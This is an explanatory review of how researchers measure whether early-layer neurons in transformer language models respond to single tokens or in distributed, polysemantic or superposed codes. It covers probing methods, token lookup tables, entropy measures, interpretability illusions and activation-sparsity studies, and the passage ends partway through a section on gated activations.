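# Sparse and distributed responses to tokens in the early-layer neurons of language models

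## What is an early-layer neuron, and what would make its code sparse or distributed?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each adjust a list of numbers for every position in the text. Each layer contains many simple units called neurons, and researchers have long hoped to learn how a model works by finding out what each neuron responds to. This works poorly in the first layers, where a few neurons respond to a single word but many more respond to a mix of words and word pieces that seem unrelated.

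One explanation is that such a neuron is part of a code spread over several neurons and can't be interpreted without the others. Testing that idea on the early layers (roughly the first quarter of a model's depth) requires clear definitions, because researchers use "sparse", "distributed", "polysemantic" and "superposed" loosely and sometimes interchangeably.

### From a token to a neuron

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are the words, word pieces or symbols that the model handles as single units. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes an open 20-billion-parameter model whose tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token can be quite unlike a word, since some in this vocabulary are runs of up to 24 spaces, which help with computer code.

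The model then uses a table to look up the token's embedding, which is a vector of 6,144 numbers in GPT-NeoX-20B. This vector is the start of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

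Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of neurons in seven models, give the equation for what an MLP layer does to the stream. With $h$ for the stream's vector at one position, and lightly simplified notation, it is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\gamma$ rescales the vector to a standard size. For a single neuron $i$ the inner part comes down to

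$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\big)$$

The input weights $w_i$ are a template whose dot product with the stream is large when the two point the same way. The layer adds the bias $b_i$ to this dot product, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ suppresses negative results. If the bias is −2.5, a token that matches the template with strength 3.0 leaves 0.5, and the neuron fires; a match of 2.0 leaves −0.5, and the neuron stays silent or nearly so. The activation $a_i$ then multiplies the neuron's output weights, one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the layer adds the result to the stream. "Neuron" here means the number $a_i$, just after the nonlinearity, which is also where Gurnee and colleagues measure.

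The choice of $\sigma$ affects what counts as a silent neuron. The simplest choice, ReLU, is $\max(0, x)$, so a silent neuron outputs exactly zero. GELU is $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It looks like a smoothed ReLU but dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17. A silent GELU neuron can therefore output a range of small values, so anyone counting firing neurons has to pick a cutoff.

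Gated layers depart further from this picture. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two sets of input weights and multiplied the results:

$$\text{SwiGLU:}\quad \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU, and $\otimes$ multiplies neuron by neuron. The factor $xV$ can have either sign, so a gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs may well occur on different inputs. In Shazeer's test on a 12-layer encoder-decoder model, log-perplexity (lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU, at equal parameter count and with a third fewer neurons. Shazeer gave no technical explanation for the gain. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted the design (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). The models in the study by Gurnee and colleagues use GELU, so findings about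 their neurons may not hold for gated ones.

### What reaches a neuron in the first layer

In the classic transformer the two parts of a layer run in series. Attention adds its result to the stream, and the MLP layer then reads the updated stream. GPT-NeoX-20B runs them in parallel instead:

$$x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

FF is the MLP layer and LN is the rescaling step. Attention and the MLP layer both take the same $x$, so the MLP layer doesn't receive the output of the attention in the same layer. Black and colleagues chose this design for speed; it had raised throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase.

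The Pythia models, which EleutherAI built for research and Gurnee and colleagues studied, have the same arrangement. According to *Pythia* (2023), they also use rotary position embeddings, which encode word order inside the attention computation and add nothing to the token's own vector. The input to Pythia's first MLP layer is therefore only the embedding of the current token, unaffected by earlier words or the token's position in the text.

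A first-layer neuron in Pythia is therefore a lookup table with one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, and a researcher can write out the whole table by running every token through once. Such a neuron can respond to "security", but it responds the same way whatever came before, so it cannot detect the phrase "social security". Neurons can detect phrases from the second layer on, after the first layer's attention has added information about the neighbouring words.

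In a model that runs attention and the MLP in series, a first-layer neuron receives information that attention has already brought in from earlier tokens. In the older GPT models, the embedding also includes a learned vector for the position. The same token can therefore produce different activations in different sentences. A first-layer neuron could detect a phrase in a serial model but not in Pythia, so two papers' results for "layer 0" may not be comparable.

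### Why a single neuron might mean something

The individual numbers inside a network may not mean anything, and in the residual stream there is no reason to expect them to. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the stream by any angle, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, the model's behaviour would not change. Coordinate 17 of the stream is therefore no more special than any other direction in the same space.

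The neurons of an MLP layer are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes what the layer computes, so the neurons are not interchangeable with other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features, the properties of the input that the model represents, to line up with single neurons.

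This is only an incentive, though. Gurnee and colleagues also qualify the contrast with the residual stream, since quirks of the training procedure may favour some of its coordinates. Attempts to interpret individual neurons have had limited success. The blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. This may partly reflect GPT-4's limits as an explainer, but it gives little support to the idea that each neuron has a single clear meaning.

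### Three meanings of "sparse"

"Early neurons are sparse" can be a claim about a neuron, about a token or about a feature:

- selectivity: few of the possible tokens make a given neuron fire;
- activation sparsity: few of a layer's neurons fire on a given token;
- sparse representation of a feature: a few neurons are enough to tell whether the feature is present.

Neuroscientists have long distinguished selectivity ("lifetime sparseness") from activation sparsity ("population sparseness"). The table of made-up activations below shows how all three properties can diverge. The features are the identities of the six tokens, and the bottom row gives, for each token, the smallest number of neurons whose summed activations can separate it from the other five with a threshold.

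| | the | seven | river | ; | blue | Paris | Tokens that fire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Neuron D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Neurons that fire | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | |
| Neurons needed to identify it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

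Neuron A is the most selective of the four neurons because it fires only on "the". This makes "the" the easiest token to identify, since A's activity is enough to distinguish it from the others. The response to "the" is still dense, because all four neurons fire on it. "Blue" is the reverse case. Only neuron D fires on it, but D also fires on three other tokens, so identifying "blue" depends on two other neurons, B and C, both being silent.

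Averages hide all this. Twelve of the 24 cells in the table are active, so the average neuron fires on half of the tokens and the average token activates half of the neurons. Both averages count the same cells, so they always agree when neurons are treated as simply on or off, as Foldiak and Endres (2008) note in *Sparse coding*, an encyclopedia article on neural codes. They can differ under measures that take the strength of firing into account. Foldiak and Endres also give the extreme case of neurons that are perfect copies of each other. If a thousand neurons fired on "the" and on nothing else, each would be as selective as possible, but activity on "the" would be as dense as possible.

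To find out how many neurons carry a feature, Gurnee and colleagues use sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict the feature from at most $k$ neurons. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from those neurons, but not that the model uses it as a unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) gives the example of a network with one neuron for red circles, another for red squares, and so on for every combination of shape and colour. A probe could predict "red" perfectly by adding up the activations of the neurons for red shapes, though it would be odd to say that the network has a "red" feature.

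### Local, sparse and population codes

Most of this vocabulary comes from neuroscience. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told a story about a surgeon who cuts out the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to "grandmother cells". He was joking about the idea that particular cells might encode a complex concept. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) traces the phrase into textbooks and finds that nobody defined it clearly. For example, it was unclear whether such a cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed similar "gnostic units" at about the same time. Researchers later found the best-known candidate in an epilepsy patient with implanted electrodes. This neuron responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but *How Human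 Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

A local code uses separate neurons for each item. It is easy to decode, and items do not interfere with each other, but $N$ on-off neurons can represent only $N$ items. A dense code is the opposite extreme. About half of the neurons are active for any item, and the whole pattern identifies it, so $N$ neurons can form up to $2^N$ patterns. However, Foldiak and Endres explain that decoding a dense code requires the whole population, and that two items present at once are hard to tell apart. Sparse codes are a compromise in which each item activates a small and different set of neurons.

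In the related idea of population coding, many broadly tuned cells jointly encode a quantity. Mahan and Georgopoulos (2013) review the standard case in *Motor directional tuning across brain areas*. Neurons involved in reaching respond to a wide range of directions, so the activity of any one neuron predicts the arm's direction poorly, but the activity of the whole population predicts it accurately.

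Gurnee and colleagues map these ideas onto language models, matching dedicated neurons to local codes, superposition to sparse codes, and features that need a full layer to population codes. The match between superposition and sparse codes is loose, because superposition is a claim about how many features there are, while a sparse code, as Foldiak and Endres define it, requires only that few neurons be active at a time.

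### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

A polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated features, and a monosemantic or dedicated neuron fires for one. Both definitions depend on what counts as a feature. For example, a neuron that fires on "Paris" and "Berlin" is polysemantic if the features are single words, but dedicated if "European capital" is a feature. There is no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues use the term for a property of the input that most people would recognise. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues prefer to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

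In a distributed code, a combination of neurons represents each item. In the classic account, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. The combination can be small; two neurons are enough to identify "seven" in the table above.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues make this precise for linear representations, in which each feature has its own direction in activation space. These directions form the columns of a matrix $W$, and the features are in superposition if $W^TW$ is not invertible. This is always the case when $W$ has more columns than rows.

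Now take a layer with only two neurons and two tokens to represent. Let "seven" produce the activations (2, 1) and "river" produce (1, 2). Both neurons fire on both words, so both are polysemantic, and each word is a pattern over the pair, so the code is distributed. But there is no superposition:

$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has determinant 9, so it has an inverse. Doubling the first neuron's activation, subtracting the second's and dividing by three gives exactly 1 for "seven" and 0 for "river". The features just don't line up with individual neurons.

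A mixture can also be useful to the computation. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. The natural solution uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big]$$

and so it has neurons that respond to the sum and to the difference. Someone who varied one input at a time would find a neuron that fires when either number is large and might call it polysemantic, although the layer has more neurons than inputs.

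A code can be distributed with no polysemantic neurons at all. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons represent coloured shapes. With four shapes in four colours, a local code needs sixteen neurons. Eight are enough if four stand for the colours and four for the shapes, and a green square is then a joint pattern over the "green" neuron and the "square" neuron, each of which has one clear meaning. Olah calls this composition, and regards it as a rival strategy to superposition and not a milder form of it. A superposed code could manage with four neurons, since four on-off units have sixteen patterns, but no single neuron would then mean anything much, and most colours and shapes would be impossible to pick out with a linear probe. (Counting the sixteen combinations as the features would make even the eight-neuron code formally superposed, so here too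 the verdict depends on the list of features.)

If the identity of each token counts as a feature, the table of six tokens is a case of superposition, because it fits six features into four neurons. Adding the values of neurons B and D to detect "seven" gives 4 for "seven", but it also gives 2 for "the", "river", ";" and "blue". The literature calls these half-strength false alarms interference, and they are a drawback of superposition. A threshold at 3 removes them here.

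A list of unrelated tokens that fire a neuron is therefore evidence of polysemanticity, but only indirect evidence of superposition. The blog post takes the same position. Its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, and acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of other causes in such models.

Counting neurons gives some reason to expect that tokens share them in early layers. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which would be 24,576 in GPT-NeoX-20B. That is less than half of the model's 50,257 tokens, so a layer of that size could not dedicate a neuron to each token, let alone to phrases as well. But it may not need to, because the embedding already carries the token's identity in the residual stream, and the MLP layer can limit its responses to the distinctions that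 later layers use.

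## How is a neuron's response to tokens measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

Whether an early neuron looks dedicated or mixed depends partly on how researchers collect its responses. In Pythia's first layer, a neuron's response depends only on the current token, so researchers can collect every response by running each token through once. Elsewhere, the response usually depends on the preceding text too, and nobody can try every possible text, so researchers work from a sample. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the sample they keep.

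### Top activating examples

The quickest method is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly. Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the top 20 passages for each neuron in several language models.

Reading such lists by hand is slow, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to produce the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons mentioned earlier. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another copy of GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the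 predicted and real activations. Most explanations scored poorly, but OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons.

A description can get a high correlation score by predicting a few very strong activations correctly, even if it leaves out many things that make the neuron fire more weakly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter test, checking whether the neuron fires on all the inputs that fit the explanation and on no others. Even the most confident GPT-4 explanations had high error rates on this test.

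A list of top examples can mislead because it contains only the passages where the neuron fires most strongly. Even if all 20 passages feature the word "security", the neuron may not respond to most other occurrences of that word. It may also fire at half strength on hundreds of words that aren't on the list.

### Average activation for each token

A fuller method averages the neuron's activation over all occurrences of each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this slightly more robust than reading top examples. They had used sparse probes to find neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. The token averages suggested that most of these neurons also responded to other words connected with the athlete's sport. The hockey neuron instead seemed to be about Canada.

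Researchers can also ask how much of a neuron's variation the token accounts for. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), the test starts from a hypothesis such as "this neuron fires on the word 'on'". Each position in the text gets a label $y$, which is 1 where the hypothesis predicts firing and 0 elsewhere. The score is the reduction in the variance of the activation $v$ once the label is known:

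$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of positions with label 1. Suppose the word makes up 1% of the text. If the neuron's activation is 5 on every occurrence and 0 everywhere else, the activation has no variance within either group, so the score is 1. If it fires on only half of the occurrences, the score drops to about 0.5.

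An earlier study of translation models, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), used a broader version that conditions on the identity of the current token, whatever it is. This version can give a high score to a neuron that isn't selective for any one token. For example, a first-layer Pythia neuron that fires equally on 40 rare, equally frequent and unrelated tokens would score 1, because the current token completely determines its activation. Testing the same neuron against any one of the 40 tokens would give a score of only about 0.025.

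### Token lookup tables

Researchers can properly test a table of token responses by using it to predict a neuron's firing on new text. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for every MLP neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model uses SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once.

For each neuron, Foote and colleagues took the top 20 passages from Neuroscope, built a table from ten of them and tested it on the other ten. The table stores the highest activation seen for each token, or 0 if the token did not appear. A neuron counts as firing when its activation exceeds half of its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of actual firings that the table predicted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. They scored only the prediction of firings, because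 a table that never predicted a firing would be right on nearly every token.

They compared this with a table that stores each token and the five tokens before it, and with their own method, N2G. N2G trims each passage to the shortest stretch that keeps at least half of the activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to find which ones matter, and tries likely substitutes for those. The result is a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context they need.

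| Layer | Token lookup: precision / recall / F1 | N-gram lookup: precision / recall / F1 | N2G: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.84 / 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.36 / 0.90 / 0.44 | 0.96 / 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.82 / 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.29 / 0.85 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.75 / 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.23 / 0.82 / 0.30 | 0.91 / 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.71 / 0.45 |
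| 4 | 0.22 / 0.78 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.66 / 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 / 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.68 / 0.37 |

(The F1 values are averages over neurons, so they differ from what the average precision and recall would give.)

In layer 0, an average of 89% of firings fell on tokens that had already fired the neuron in the first ten passages. But more than half of the predicted firings did not happen, because the same token in a different place left the neuron below the threshold. In this model, then, such a token is close to necessary for a strong response but far from sufficient. The failed predictions must come from context or position, because if the activation depended on the current token alone, as it does in Pythia's first layer, a token that fired the neuron once would fire it every time, and precision would be 1.

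The n-gram table is almost always right when the whole sequence matches, but it misses 87% of firings in layer 0 because exact sequences rarely recur. N2G keeps only the context that seems to matter and raises F1 from the token table's 0.53 to 0.68. Some of the variation in layer 0 firing that the token doesn't explain therefore depends on fairly simple context. The token becomes less informative with depth, and by layer 5 only a fifth of the token table's predicted firings are correct.

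Other choices would probably have changed these numbers. The table stores the highest activation for each token, which favours recall over precision; a table of averages would predict fewer firings. All the test passages also come from the neuron's top 20, so they are weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary text. Foote and colleagues also chose a SoLU model because they expected its neurons to be easier to interpret than most.

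Bills and colleagues used a table of each token's average activation as a baseline for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They also had GPT-4 write explanations from the top entries in the table. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that the explanation scores fall with depth. Comparing the explanations with the token table also led Bills and colleagues to neurons with less trivial behaviour, such as some that respond to similes.

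Token identity still matters well beyond the early layers. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) adds a per-token table to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Swapping the rewritten activations into layer 12 of Pythia 1.4B raised the model's prediction loss by 0.076 without the table and by 0.045 with it.

### Token entropy

Token entropy condenses a neuron's whole table into one number. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define it in three steps. In slightly simplified notation, with $a(j)$ for the activation at position $j$, $d_j$ for the token there and $N$ for the number of tokens in the corpus, they are

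$$\mu_d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j:\,d_j=d}a(j),\qquad p_d=\frac{\mu_d}{\sum_{d'}\mu_{d'}},\qquad H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d$$

Low entropy means a few tokens account for most of the neuron's activation. A neuron with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of about 0.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with four equal shares has about 1.39 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally weighted tokens, which is about 1.5 in the first case and 4 in the second.

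Takahashi and colleagues describe $\mu_d$ as the neuron's mean response to token $d$, but the formula divides by $N$ instead of the number of times $d$ occurs, so it weights tokens by frequency. Suppose a neuron responds with strength 1 to "the", "river" and "blue", and the corpus contains "the" 90 times and the other two words five times each. The shares are then 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the neuron looks nearly dedicated to "the" although it responds just as strongly to all three. With true averages, the shares would be equal and the entropy would be 1.10. Both versions are reasonable, since the frequency-weighted one measures what the neuron does on typical text and the other measures its response to the vocabulary regardless of how often each token occurs.

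In ordinary 24-layer models, Takahashi and colleagues found an entropy of about 9.3 to 9.5 in layers 0 to 5, followed by a sharp drop. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the maximum would be 10.4 if the entropy was computed with natural logarithms. This suggests very broad responses in the first quarter of the model, but it isn't direct evidence about MLP neurons, because the paper uses "neuron" for a coordinate of the hidden state that passes between layers. The paper is also mainly about models trained to keep most of those coordinates at zero. In ordinary models the coordinates can be negative, as can GELU activations, and the shares used to compute the entropy are then no longer proportions.

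Entropy also does not depend on what the tokens mean. A neuron that fires equally on four capital cities has the same entropy, 1.39, as one that fires equally on four unrelated words. Takahashi and colleagues therefore add a "semantic entropy". They take the tokens to which a neuron responds strongly, compare the embeddings of every pair and measure how widely the similarities spread. However, equally unrelated tokens would also have similarities clustered near one value, so they could get a low score too.

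### The same neuron in different text

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, the model's second layer, shows how much the choice of text can matter. When Gurnee and colleagues examined it on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, it fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and one beginning "International Coven". But on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe". Someone who read only that list would probably think the neuron responds only to a German word fragment.

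Searching more text made the list more misleading here. Twenty examples out of 10 billion tokens is one in 500 million, so whichever feature produces the most extreme activations can fill nearly all the places, even though the neuron still responds to other things.

The choice of text can also mislead, because a neuron's top sentences may suggest a different pattern in each dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the older language model BERT using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates and reported events, and in novels they described characters taking out or passing objects. Each list looked coherent by itself. Across the four datasets, the team counted an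 average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Another test measured how easily people see patterns that mean little. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in the same space, and 14% of the random sets. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself is a meaningful unit.

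Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest several causes:

- The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so the extremes in a given direction come from different places.
- Similar sentences lie close together, so if one of them reaches the top of the list its neighbours often do too.
- Some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The most atypical 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations on that dataset, but the illusion persisted without them.

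These percentages can't be assumed to hold for early MLP neurons, because the "neurons" in the study are 768 coordinates of a final-layer vector that represents a whole sentence. There is less reason to expect these coordinates to be special than MLP neurons, so it is less surprising that random directions did as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurs there too, but did not test this fully.

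### Rare phrases and firing thresholds

Averages don't focus only on extreme activations, but they can hide rare responses. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on "security" when it follows "social", and 0 on every other use of the word. If "security" occurs 10,000 times in the sample and follows "social" only 50 times, its average activation is 0.02. The neuron detects the phrase perfectly, yet this average is lower than that of a token that always produces a negligible activation of 0.1.

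Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It separated titles from randomly chosen other tokens with an F1 above 0.95. But in the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Section headings were so rare among the random comparison tokens that they hardly affected the score.

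The number of tokens a neuron appears to respond to can depend on the cutoff for "firing". For example, a neuron might have activations of 4.0 on "security", 2.2 on "river", 1.5 on "blue" and 0.9 on "seven". *Neuron to Graph* sets the threshold at half of the maximum, so the neuron would fire on two tokens. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes learned features, uses 60% of the maximum for one method and 30% for another, which would give one token and three tokens respectively. The 2024 study of GPT-2 neurons counts any activation above zero, which would give four.

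A threshold relative to the maximum also has the same weakness as top examples. If a larger sample included a German word with an activation of 9, half of the maximum would be 4.5. None of the original four tokens would count, and the neuron would appear to respond only to the German word.

### What later work changed

Several researchers now draw their examples from more varied text. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, combines chatbot conversations with web pages. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports how many parts of the Pile each neuron's top prompts come from, which is always at least two. More varied text reduces the risk of mistaking a pattern specific to one dataset for the neuron's meaning, but it would not have helped with neuron 111, since both of its samples came from the Pile.

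Other methods include examples below the very strongest activations. One baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025) picks 15 examples at random from the top 1,000. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples at several high percentiles, groups the examples by similarity and describes each group separately. This suits mixed neurons better, but the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance, so the number of descriptions doesn't measure how many meanings the neuron has.

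Explanation scores can still depend heavily on which examples are drawn for scoring. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring of learned features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For the correlation score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more reliably than expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

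*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) treats the choice of text as part of the measurement. For each of 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, Wilam generated prompts with known proportions of surrounding code. The method takes the neuron's response to the element's token, subtracts its response to the same token in another role, such as "for" inside a comment, and divides the difference by the neuron's usual variation at that kind of position. It then repeats the measurement with a second set of prompts to estimate the noise.

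Wilam applied this to all layers of OpenCoder-1.5B, a gated model, and listed the 5% of neurons with the largest response to each element. Cruder definitions of "usual variation" produced different lists. For 78 to 167 of the 169 elements, depending on the definition, the list changed more than it did when the prompts were redrawn.

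## How many early neurons fire on a token, and do some respond to only one word?

The choice of threshold matters least in ReLU models, where any nonzero value counts as firing. Counts of active neurons are therefore clearest in these models, although most current models use other nonlinearities.

### Activity by depth

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted the neurons that fired in OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used over 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents, mathematics problems and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. These "dead" neurons were common only in the first half of each model, and larger models had more of them. The remaining neurons fired least often in the layers with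 the most dead neurons.

A neuron that does not fire on any of 20 million tokens may still have a use, since it could respond to a phrase too rare to appear in the sample. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no such dead neurons, and its neurons did not seem selective for particular tokens. It rescales the stream after the attention and MLP layers, while the other OPT models rescale it before them. Voita and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

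In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) studied a six-layer ReLU model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons fire on an average token and how many fire at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. For each neuron that fires at all in a 512-token sequence, they also measured how often it fires.

| Layer | Neurons firing on an average token | Neurons firing at least once in the batch | Share of a sequence on which the median active neuron fires |
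|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 0.6% |

On an average token, about 1,300 neurons (4.1%) fire in layer 0, which is typical for this model. But they come from an unusually small pool, because 87% of the layer's neurons never fire in the whole batch. The 13.3% that do fire are active on 31% of tokens on average (4.1/13.3), and the most active quarter of those that fire in a sequence do so on more than 59% of its tokens. Neurons that fire this often can't be detectors for a single word. Wild and Anderson suggest that tokens in layer 0 mostly activate the same neurons at different strengths, while higher layers come closer to an on-off code.

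This seems to conflict with the OPT result, where the living neurons fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead ones. Sample size explains part of the conflict. A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens would count as alive in 20 million tokens but would usually be silent in a batch of 8,192, so Wild and Anderson's method leaves out the neurons that fire most rarely. Sample size doesn't explain why the other neurons in layer 0 fire so much more often than those in later layers, which may be a real difference between this small model and OPT.

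Wild and Anderson also tested whether the silent neurons mattered. At step 50,000 of a million-step training run, they identified the neurons that did not fire in the current batch, about 30% across all layers, and held them at zero from then on. Accuracy did not measurably change, but it collapsed when they switched off the same share of neurons at random. Losing a detector for a very rare word would hardly change average accuracy, so the silent neurons could have included a few such detectors, but most of them probably contributed little.

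The number of neurons in use also depends on how the model is trained. Layer 0 used 13% of its neurons at the learning rate in the table and 37% at a third of that rate. In a separate run, layer 0 used 7,455 neurons, so Wild and Anderson trained a new model with only that many neurons in the layer and similar cuts elsewhere. Its layer 0 used only 1,364 of them, and the model performed substantially worse. Low use therefore doesn't show that a layer has more neurons than it needs.

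Few neurons fire in the early layers of a recent model designed for sparsity, too. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU in the gate and an added penalty on the size of the activations. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons per layer. An average of 911 neurons per layer fired on each token without the penalty, and fewer than 30 did with a mild penalty. The model with the mild penalty scored an average of 46.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for a non-sparse version.

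The first two layers of the sparse model were the least active, and activity then rose to a peak within the first half of the layers. Since the penalty treats all layers equally, the model may lose the least by keeping neurons silent in the early layers. Activity also varied a lot between tokens. Pieces of web links and words like "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons. "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among the words that activated the most neurons.

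### Models without exact zeros

Gated layers have largely replaced both plain ReLU and plain GELU layers, according to *Prox* (2026), and SwiGLU is the most widely used kind. The nonlinearity in SwiGLU is Swish, also known as SiLU:

$$\text{Swish}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

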